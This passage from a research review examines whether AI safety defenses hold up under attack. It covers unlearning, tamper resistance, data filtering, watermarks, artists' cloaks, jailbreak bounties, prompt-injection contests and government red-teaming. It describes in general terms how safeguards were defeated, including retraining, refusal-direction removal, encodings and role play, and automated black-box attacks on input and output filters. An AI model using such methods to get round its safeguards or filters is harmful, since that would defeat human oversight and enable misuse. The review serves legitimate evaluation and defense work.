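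The result was different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of made-up people and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was under 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of this information. This is only one dataset, but researchers often test unlearning on fictional information, as Łucki and colleagues note, so they may be testing their methods on the kind of information where unlearning works best.

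A model may still contain the knowledge even if the retraining attack fails to recover it. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a different place, so retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest. They tried to create a hard case by training a model to conceal some people's birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 35% to 83%. Their test also requires separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

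Both studies used models that are now old, but later work supports them. *REBEL* (2026) describes a program that evolves jailbreak prompts, and reports that these prompts often recovered knowledge that several widely used unlearning methods had supposedly removed, even though the methods had passed ordinary tests. Because the attack works through prompts, it bears more directly on black-box claims. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), still ranks the work by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning. The survey also describes a side effect of unlearning, in which words from the removed material trigger bad answers to harmless questions.

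Developers of unlearning methods have started to run the retraining test themselves. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to every saved version of its model and compares versions that had forgotten equally much before the attack. Adding the paper's method consistently reduced the knowledge that retraining restored. This result is self-reported, but the comparison is fairer than the usual one, because a method that forgets more to begin with can otherwise look more robust.

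### Small changes in the tests of open weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can usually remove ordinary refusal training with a few steps of retraining. Two defenses from 2024 aim to prevent this. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material toward noise. During training, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates several steps of harmful retraining and adjusts the weights so that the model would still behave well afterward.

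RepNoise's developers reported that a model treated with it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to withstand its developers' "rigorous red-teaming evaluation", which used 28 attacks. Its abstract claims resistance to hundreds of retraining steps, while the longest attack in the tests ran for 5,000.

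Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which they first released in December 2024, tested both defenses and stayed within each one's threat model. They used the builders' released models and began with the builders' own code, then changed one detail at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the training data and run the same attack five times | TAR: the best run scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions for all three attacks, where the builders had reported about 25% for two and 45% for the third |
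| The same change | RepNoise: at two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as an undefended model |
| Replace the builders' retraining program with a standard one | Both: attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Begin the retraining more gently | TAR: an attack that had sometimes failed now always recovered most of the knowledge |
| Put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers | First version of TAR: accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45% with no retraining |

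The builders' code had kept the training data in a fixed order, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published numbers, but each was only one result from a wide range of possible results. An attacker who holds the weights can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If one run in three succeeds, five runs give an 87% chance of at least one success.

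TAR resisted some attacks because the gradients became enormous in the first few steps of retraining and left the attacker with a useless model. A gentler start to retraining avoids the problem. TAR had made one common way of retraining unstable but had not removed the knowledge. Retraining on harmless biology texts, which the unlearning was supposed to leave alone, also brought most of that knowledge back. RepNoise largely failed after retraining on only 100 harmless examples.

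The 28 attacks were less varied than they sound. Against the biology version of TAR, 20 of them used the same kind of retraining on the same data with different settings. One attack retrained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a common technique that takes little compute. It had already largely broken TAR in the builders' own tests, which they reported but did not stress in their claims.

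The TAR team had discussed its work with five of the people who later re-evaluated it, and asked them to test a second version of the model. The second version no longer revealed the knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned when prompted in chat format, but it had become overly sensitive to ordinary biology questions.

### Later tests of tamper resistance

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader search, attacking 21 open models in nine ways and trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may agree to harmful requests without being able to help. The best attack on each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. Five of the models had added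 defenses, including Circuit Breakers, which Schwinn and Geisler broke in 2024, and TAR.

Not all of these failures contradict what the developers claimed. Circuit Breakers was built mainly to stop jailbreaks, and TAR's developers reported only marginal gains when they used it to preserve refusals, the property *TamperBench* measures. The results are more useful for deciding whether to rely on these defenses when releasing a model than for checking the original claims. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while the best defenses last only several hundred when others test them.

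Retraining may not even be necessary. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, removed from the weights the internal pattern most closely associated with refusing. This requires the weights and some sample prompts, but no training. They tried it on TAR and on SEAM, a defense designed to make harmful retraining ruin the model. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, before and after the attack, for a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

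| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR appears to have helped a good deal, though how much is uncertain. A second table, supposedly from the same search, lists TAR's rates after the attack as 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of both defenses, which may be weaker than the originals. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 attack variants worked on it, but ten well-chosen variants achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

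Neither defense's developers had claimed to stop this kind of attack, so the result does not refute their claims. But it shows that their threat model left out an attack that takes fewer resources than the one they defended against. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that consider only harmful retraining.

Developers of open models could run such attacks before release to find out how dangerous a model becomes without its defenses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading developers were doing this rigorously as of July 2025.

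### Leaving the knowledge out

Since removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult, an alternative is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

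They then attacked the models by retraining them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, and resisted the retraining more than ten times as long as models with defenses added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid Circuit Breakers, had no effect on the filtered models.

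There is good reason to expect filtering to do better than unlearning, because retraining an unlearned model recovers knowledge it still contains, while the attacker has to teach a filtered model from the beginning. But the 10,000-step figure is self-reported, and such figures have shrunk when others ran the test. O'Brien and colleagues made four retraining runs with a single learning rate, a much narrower search than the one in *TamperBench*. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and many attackers could use more computing power than that.

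Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that an attacker supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models used it as effectively as the unfiltered model did. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when an attacker retrained the model and then attached the passage to the questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

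They also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Recovered scores of about 45%, such as those for NPO under several attacks or for the first version of TAR in chat format, could therefore partly reflect better guessing. Scores above 60% are much harder to explain that way.

Other teams have since refined the idea. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes confining unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training, then deleting those weights. Undoing this took as many retraining steps as undoing strict filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents suppresses as much unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge, and that filtering works better in larger models. Both results come from the methods' own developers.

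Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added an active step to filtering. At regular intervals during training, their program pushes the model to predict some of the removed documents less well. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about one billion parameters, the amounts were:

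| Defense | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Filtering withstood 3,000 times as much text in *Deep Ignorance* as plain filtering did in Glarou and Jaggi's study, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count the defense as undone when the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, while O'Brien and colleagues test whether it can answer specialist questions in *Deep Ignorance*. The models also differ in size and subject, and Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate for each model. Token and step counts are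 therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each study defines success.

### Watermarks that an attacker can remove or forge

For watermarks, a mathematical argument limits what any defense can achieve. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without noticeably damaging the content. They prove that no strong watermark exists under two assumptions:

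- The attacker can judge whether a text or picture is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to practically any other.

The attacker starts with a marked response and changes a small piece of it at random. If the quality drops, the attacker undoes the change, and otherwise keeps it and continues. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all the good responses, whatever the starting point was. A usable detector must rarely raise an alarm over content that has nothing to do with the watermark's secret key. If its false alarm rate on such content is at most $\varepsilon$, and the final response $x_T$ differs from a truly random good response by at most $\delta$ in probability, then

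$$\Pr[\text{detector finds the mark in } x_T] \;\le\; \varepsilon + \delta.$$

More changes make $\delta$ smaller, until the detector's detection rate is barely above its false-positive rate. The attacker does not need to know the key or which watermarking scheme was used. Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove the marks of several existing text and image schemes with only minor loss of quality.

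The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which may fail for some requests because small changes cannot turn one good response into another, as with a long proof in which every line depends on the others. One could also object that an attacker with a model good enough to rewrite the text could have used that model to write it. Zhang and colleagues answer that judging and altering a response takes less ability than producing it, and they expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Their conclusion still allows for weaker watermarks, which could catch people who copy a model's output without trying to disguise it.

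The proof also does not cover forgery. If a detector still recognizes a text after someone has changed one word in twenty, an attacker can insert a false accusation against a real person into a harmless marked answer, and the detector will attribute the result to the model. A mark that disappears at the slightest change would prevent this, but anyone could remove it by altering a comma. Designers therefore have to trade protection against removal against protection against forgery.

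*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes "Erasing the Invisible", a contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Contestants received watermarked images and had to remove the watermarks while keeping image quality high. The organizers set the detector to raise a false alarm on one unmarked image in a thousand, and measured quality with a mix of pixel comparisons and measures closer to human perception. The contest had a black-box track and a "beige-box" track, where contestants had partial information. In each track, they could check their results against the leaderboard up to five times a day.

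The winners trained a network on pairs of images to undo StegaStamp, a watermark that hides a short message in a picture. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), by the team that placed fifth out of 65, reports that the detector found no mark in any of the 150 test images, with minimal loss of quality. With a sample of that size, the true detection rate could be as high as about 2%, which would still be a near-total failure. The daily feedback made the task easier than it would be without access to the detector, but a company that offers a public detector gives attackers similar feedback.

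### Cloaks for artists' pictures

Some artists use software such as Glaze to alter their pictures slightly before posting them online, to try to stop image generators from learning their style. The alterations are adversarial examples, but here the artist makes them and the person training the generator wants to defeat them.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular cloaks, tools that alter an artist's pictures slightly to stop AI models from imitating the style. The cloaks had millions of downloads, but simple ready-made steps, such as enlarging the picture with standard software, greatly weakened their protection. The researchers asked people to judge the imitations and concluded that an imitator could easily bypass every existing cloak. They studied style imitation, so their results do not settle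 the claims for Nightshade, a related tool meant to harm models trained on the altered pictures.

A cloak is in a worse position than most defenses because the artist can't update it after posting a picture. A stronger version protects only pictures posted after its release, and imitators can keep copies of the older ones until someone finds a way to defeat the cloak. A cloak would have to withstand every method invented while the artist's style is worth copying, and no test at release can establish that.

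### Why the claims failed

Weak attacks caused most of the failures of TAR and RepNoise. The defenses' developers could have found many of the problems themselves with a few more runs.

With unlearning, the problem was more with the claim. RMU's developers had acknowledged that retraining would reverse it, but the word "unlearning" suggests that nothing is left to recover. SEAM's threat model was clear but too narrow.

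If Zhang's assumptions hold, better testing cannot support a claim that a watermark is strong. Complete tamper resistance is also impossible, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can teach a model anything its builders left out. The useful question is how much data and computing power the attack requires. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similarly specific claim, stating the kind of retraining, the number of steps and the amount of text, and outsiders can check it using the released models.

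## Public contests and paid bounties

Anyone can download an open model and test its defenses for as long as they like. The makers of closed products such as Claude and ChatGPT keep the weights private, but some pay outsiders who get past their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's first large prize of this kind, in 2024, went unclaimed despite thousands of hours of attacks. In February 2025, members of the public beat a related system within a week.

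### How a developer-hosted challenge works

The host decides who may enter. Some contests are open to everyone, while in a private bounty the host invites people or selects them from applicants. Entrants usually have only black-box access.

In a jailbreak bounty, the host lists forbidden questions and pays for a universal jailbreak, but hosts define that term differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a prompting approach that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. OpenAI asks for one prompt that works on every question in its list. Someone who has to adjust the wording for each question might qualify under the first definition but not the second.

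Entrants also need feedback. If they learn immediately from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, they can improve an attack step by step, as the search program of Nasr and colleagues did. Finally, the host's publication rules determine how much others learn from the contest.

### Anthropic's invited bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are two filters around a language model. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

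To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 depending on how many they obtained. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people actively took part over two months. It estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the advertised figure of "over 3,000" is cautious.

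No entrant got all ten answers, even when Anthropic required only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When it required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best entrant got six.

One report initially appeared to win, but Anthropic found that a programming error had let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter flagged the answer. Anthropic blamed the surrounding software rather than the classifiers. This is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but someone looking for the information would not care which part had failed.

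The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute. Anthropic built an improved version that raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

### The eight-level demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The contest had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. An automatic grader decided whether each answer gave enough detail by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards.

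Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows that 339 people passed the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who did not pass any level.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a two-person team, did so in the next two days. Anthropic judged that only the team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because he had to supply parts of one answer himself and make substantial changes for some others. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic did not consider their methods universal. The successful strategies included encodings, role play and replacing telltale words with innocent ones.

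The demonstration began without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid both prizes and gave awards to the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question, but this was mostly a nuisance because entrants could resubmit. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome without these faults, and it regraded the attempts of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

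### Why the two results differed

The second contest did not involve more work. Its 3,700 hours are below the central estimate for the first. Luck is another possible explanation, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much it could account for. If attackers need $m$ hours on average for each success and their successes come at random, the chance of seeing none in $h$ hours is

$$\Pr[\text{no success}] = e^{-h/m}.$$

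The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the bounty's 4,720 hours would produce none 28% of the time, so the two results could easily come from equally strong systems. But the demonstration also produced four complete sets of answers, or one per 925 hours. At that rate, the chance of none in 4,720 hours is below 1%. The second comparison is fairer because no entrant in the bounty got all ten answers by any method. Both calculations assume that every hour is equally productive, which is unrealistic when people learn as they go, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

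The most likely cause is that the system had changed. The prototype was robust partly because it refused many requests, including many harmless ones. The demonstration seems to have used a version closer to the improved one, which had to accept ordinary requests. The questions had also changed, from ten about four kinds of weapon to eight about chemical weapons alone, and a method that works on one chemical question is more likely to work on another. Open entry may also have contributed by bringing in people Anthropic would not have thought to invite. Anthropic changed all of these at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

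Anthropic gives two reasons why its demonstration was easier to beat than a real product. A criminal has no grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and fix the weakness. Both points are sound for dangerous recipes, though an attacker with some training in chemistry could judge many answers by reading them.

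The demonstration was consistent with the earlier result, which was only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in another version of the system. Anthropic had said when it published the method that some jailbreaks might get through. The public beat the improved system within days, even though the earlier prize had gone unclaimed and the automated test had given a figure of only 4.4%.

Anthropic has since tested a successor that uses less compute. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no entrant got answers as detailed as an undefended model's to all eight target questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for supporting this work, and the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

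### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has kept its jailbreak bounties private. It opened one for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and another for GPT-5 that August (OpenAI, 2025). *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the terms of the third. In July 2026, OpenAI made the third program permanent and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

| Round | What wins the main prize | Main prize |
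|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt for all five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| Permanent program, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a preset challenge | $50,000 |

Every round required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted testers to those rounds. The GPT-5.5 round was limited to the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app.

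Cutting the list from ten questions to five made the main prize easier to win in one respect. But the April 2026 terms omit the $10,000 prize that both 2025 rounds offered to the first team that answered every question using several prompts. Under the 2026 terms, a team that needed a different prompt for each question could receive only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, even though it would have obtained every answer, which is what a person trying to make a weapon wants.

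The requirement to avoid moderation is easier to defend. A jailbreak that triggers moderation is less dangerous than one that does not, because in a real product the attacker may lose their account.

When OpenAI doubled the reward, it did not announce whether anyone had won the original $25,000. A company might raise a prize because nobody has claimed it, or because someone has and the company wants to attract more people like the winner.

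### Public bounties for other flaws

OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people interested in them to its occasional private campaigns. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with a suggested fix.

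A prompt injection qualifies for OpenAI's bounty if planted text can hijack a user's agent at least half the time. This rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some serious attacks. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to a thousand people could expect to hijack 200 agents.

OpenAI pays considerably more for ordinary software flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported a top reward of $20,000 when the company's bug bounty program began in 2023, and OpenAI raised it to $100,000 in March 2025. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced an internal security exercise with an outside firm, Cathedral, and better terms for people who report bugs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward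 ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

These changes apply to software flaws, and the biology bounty is unchanged. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* includes an OpenAI example in which the payment for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577, slightly more than OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. The software bounty also pays for each qualifying flaw, whereas the biology rounds of 2025 and April 2026 offered the full prize only to the first winner.

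### Contests that publish their attacks

Outside organizations have run larger contests and released more of what they collected. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 of these attempts succeeded.

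Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but a persistent attacker is much more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. The observed results were similar, as nearly all agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries.

Zou and colleagues then turned some of the strongest attacks into a fixed test and ran it on 19 models. They found little connection between a model's robustness and its size or general ability. The attacks often worked on models other than the one they were written for, unlike most of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed, probably in part because Zou and colleagues had kept unusually effective ones.

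In LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest, entrants wrote emails containing hidden instructions and won if an AI assistant that read the emails took an action its user had not authorized. Several defenses protected the assistant. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants. They released all the attacks and the contest's code. Microsoft's own researchers had devised one of the defenses, Spotlighting, so the company was not a neutral host, but anyone can check its conclusions against the data.

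Other researchers can use a full record, including the failed attempts, to see how attackers changed their approach after each failure, which a list of winning prompts would not show. They can also train a new detector on part of the record and test it on attacks it has not seen. Once released, however, both collections are static attack sets and have the same weakness as any fixed list.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

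An unclaimed prize is evidence that a successful attack is hard to find, and the formula above gives a rough idea of how hard. If nobody succeeds in $h$ hours, the average time needed for a success is probably more than $h/3$, at 95% confidence. For the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, this lower bound is about 1,600 hours, or ten people working full time for a month. The bounty was therefore good evidence that an amateur could not find a jailbreak in a weekend, but weak evidence that a well-funded team would fail.

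The estimate assumes that the entrants were as skilled and determined as the attackers the developer fears, which is doubtful. People who make a living from jailbreaks may prefer to keep a good one secret. Others may not apply because they can't accept a non-disclosure agreement. Entrants may also spend only a few hours on the task; the participants in Anthropic's demonstration averaged about 11 hours each.

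Prizes have also been small for the work involved. A single full award of $15,000 in Anthropic's first bounty would have come to about $3 per hour of work by all entrants combined. The demonstration paid about $15 per hour on the same basis. FAR.AI has estimated that a reliable jailbreak can cost $14,000 or more for the hardest combinations of model and misuse. An entrant who spent $14,000 would need a 56% chance of winning OpenAI's original $25,000 prize to break even, or a 28% chance with the prize at $50,000. Rational experts might well decide not to attack a system even if they could probably beat it.

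Deadlines matter as well. If Anthropic had closed its demonstration after five days, both prizes would have gone unclaimed.

A contest that defines success narrowly can also hide serious failures. Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty asked only for a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs correct help with nearly every step of making a weapon and cannot tell good advice from bad. This is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the main danger, but it is less convincing for an expert who is stuck on one step. Getting six of ten answers in full detail could help such a person, so the best partial score is more informative than the lack of a winner.

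The host also judges the entries. In the demonstration, Anthropic accepted one of four complete sets of answers as universal, explained its reasons, and paid all four entrants. A less open host could reject a borderline entry and announce that its defense had held. OpenAI's entrants would have little chance to object publicly, because their confidentiality agreements cover their findings and their communications with the company.

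### The case for vetting and secrecy

Biology bounties need more secrecy than most security work. A working jailbreak for weapons questions and the answers it produces are both dangerous. The developer may need weeks to train a new filter, and the same method may work on a competitor's model in the meantime. Entrants also have to behave like people trying to build a weapon, so the company needs to know who they are, at least so that it doesn't mistake them for real attackers.

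Open entry can bring in more reports than reviewers can handle. According to Clubic, the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, including some generated with AI. OpenAI selects from applicants, which reduces the reviewers' workload and may produce better attacks per entrant than an open contest would.

These arguments justify keeping the questions, prompts and answers private, but not withholding how many people took part, how long they worked, how many questions the best entrant answered or whether anyone won. Anthropic published nearly all of this information for its demonstration and described the winning methods only by general type.

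## Outside tests of closed, deployed safeguards

In a bounty, the developer picks the questions and makes the rules, but other outsiders test the same products on different terms. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Timm, Struppek and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), they described 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models and found no universal jailbreak in two of them. The testers used different attacks, had different access and set different bars for success, so the results may not conflict.

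### What a tester cannot see or control

Outsiders have only black-box access to a commercial model, and a filter may reveal only whether it blocked a message. Many of the strongest attacks on open models need much more access than that, so an attack on a closed product may fail only because the attacker had too little feedback to improve it.

Commercial safeguards also come in layers. Besides training the model to refuse, a company may filter the user's input and the model's answer, and monitor the model's reasoning. The tester sees only the combined result. If an attack gets past three layers and the fourth stops it, the tester may get the same refusal as if every layer had caught it, and may give up on an attack that was close to working.

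Rate limits cap how many messages an account can send, which makes long automated searches slow or impossible. Account bans can end a test, and a tester who sends fewer or milder requests to avoid a ban tests the product less thoroughly. But bans also protect the public, so a tester whose accounts are exempt from them can assess the filters but not the whole product.

Companies can change a model or its filters without telling anyone. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Friday, the tester can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw, changed something unrelated or did nothing, since a model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Nobody else can confirm Monday's result either. Successful attacks on image classifiers were convincing largely because the classifiers' builders could rerun them. A quick fix to a closed product is good for users but makes the test impossible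 to repeat.

A model's settings can also affect the results. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests by Cisco, a company that sells network and security products. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on the model's reasoning mode lowered the rate by more than 40 percentage points. Anyone repeating such a test therefore needs to know the model's exact settings as well as its name.

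### The safe-harbor proposal

Testing safeguards involves probing for harmful output, which developers' usage policies forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. A promise not to sue would be of limited use to a researcher who lost access halfway through a study. But companies have a reason to hesitate before promising not to suspend accounts, because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher.

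A US Department of Homeland Security report recommended "safe harbor" reporting processes, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that existing protections may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their ordinary channels for reporting security flaws. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks.

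Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that each company handles reports differently and that the people who judge a report have an incentive to play down its severity. The two are not neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from easier access, but he also has direct experience of the problem. They say that even established organizations get little advantage from their reputation. Testers' protection still depends largely on the agreement each can get from each company.

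### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's best-known figure is a roughly 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break a safeguard. The Institute compared two unnamed models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, by recording how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak that got each model to answer most requests about biological misuse.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
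|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Kind of attack | Publicly known | New and complex |
| Requests answered | 98% | 89% |

The time needed rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to seven hours, but the two times cover different work. The ten minutes went into finding and applying an existing attack, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. If a suitable attack had been public when the later model came out, the expert might have needed only minutes again. The rise therefore partly reflects the later model's resistance to the attacks in circulation. That is a real improvement, but a newly published attack that worked would undo it until the company responded.

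Xander Davies, a member of the Institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. He adds that one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. That 30-fold difference within one model is nearly as large as the difference between the two models in the table. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Comparing two models on one subject can't support a general claim that safeguards became 40 times stronger in six months.

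Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in filters and additional training, not to the models' growing intelligence. In a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Uneven investment would explain why protection is uneven, since companies have spent most on the subjects that worry them most. UK AISI found it much easier to get answers outside biology, and even within one kind of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

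UK AISI's jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Still, UK AISI warns that a high compliance rate doesn't show how much danger there is, because an answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It also expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, though a skilled attacker could do so in one working day.

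### The automated attack of February 2026

Expert time is a poor measure of robustness once a program can search for attacks. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes a fully automated attack on two of the strongest filters in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. The program had black-box access and learned only whether the filter had blocked each query. UK AISI developed each attack on a small number of questions and then tested it on other questions about biological misuse.

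| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Cost | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

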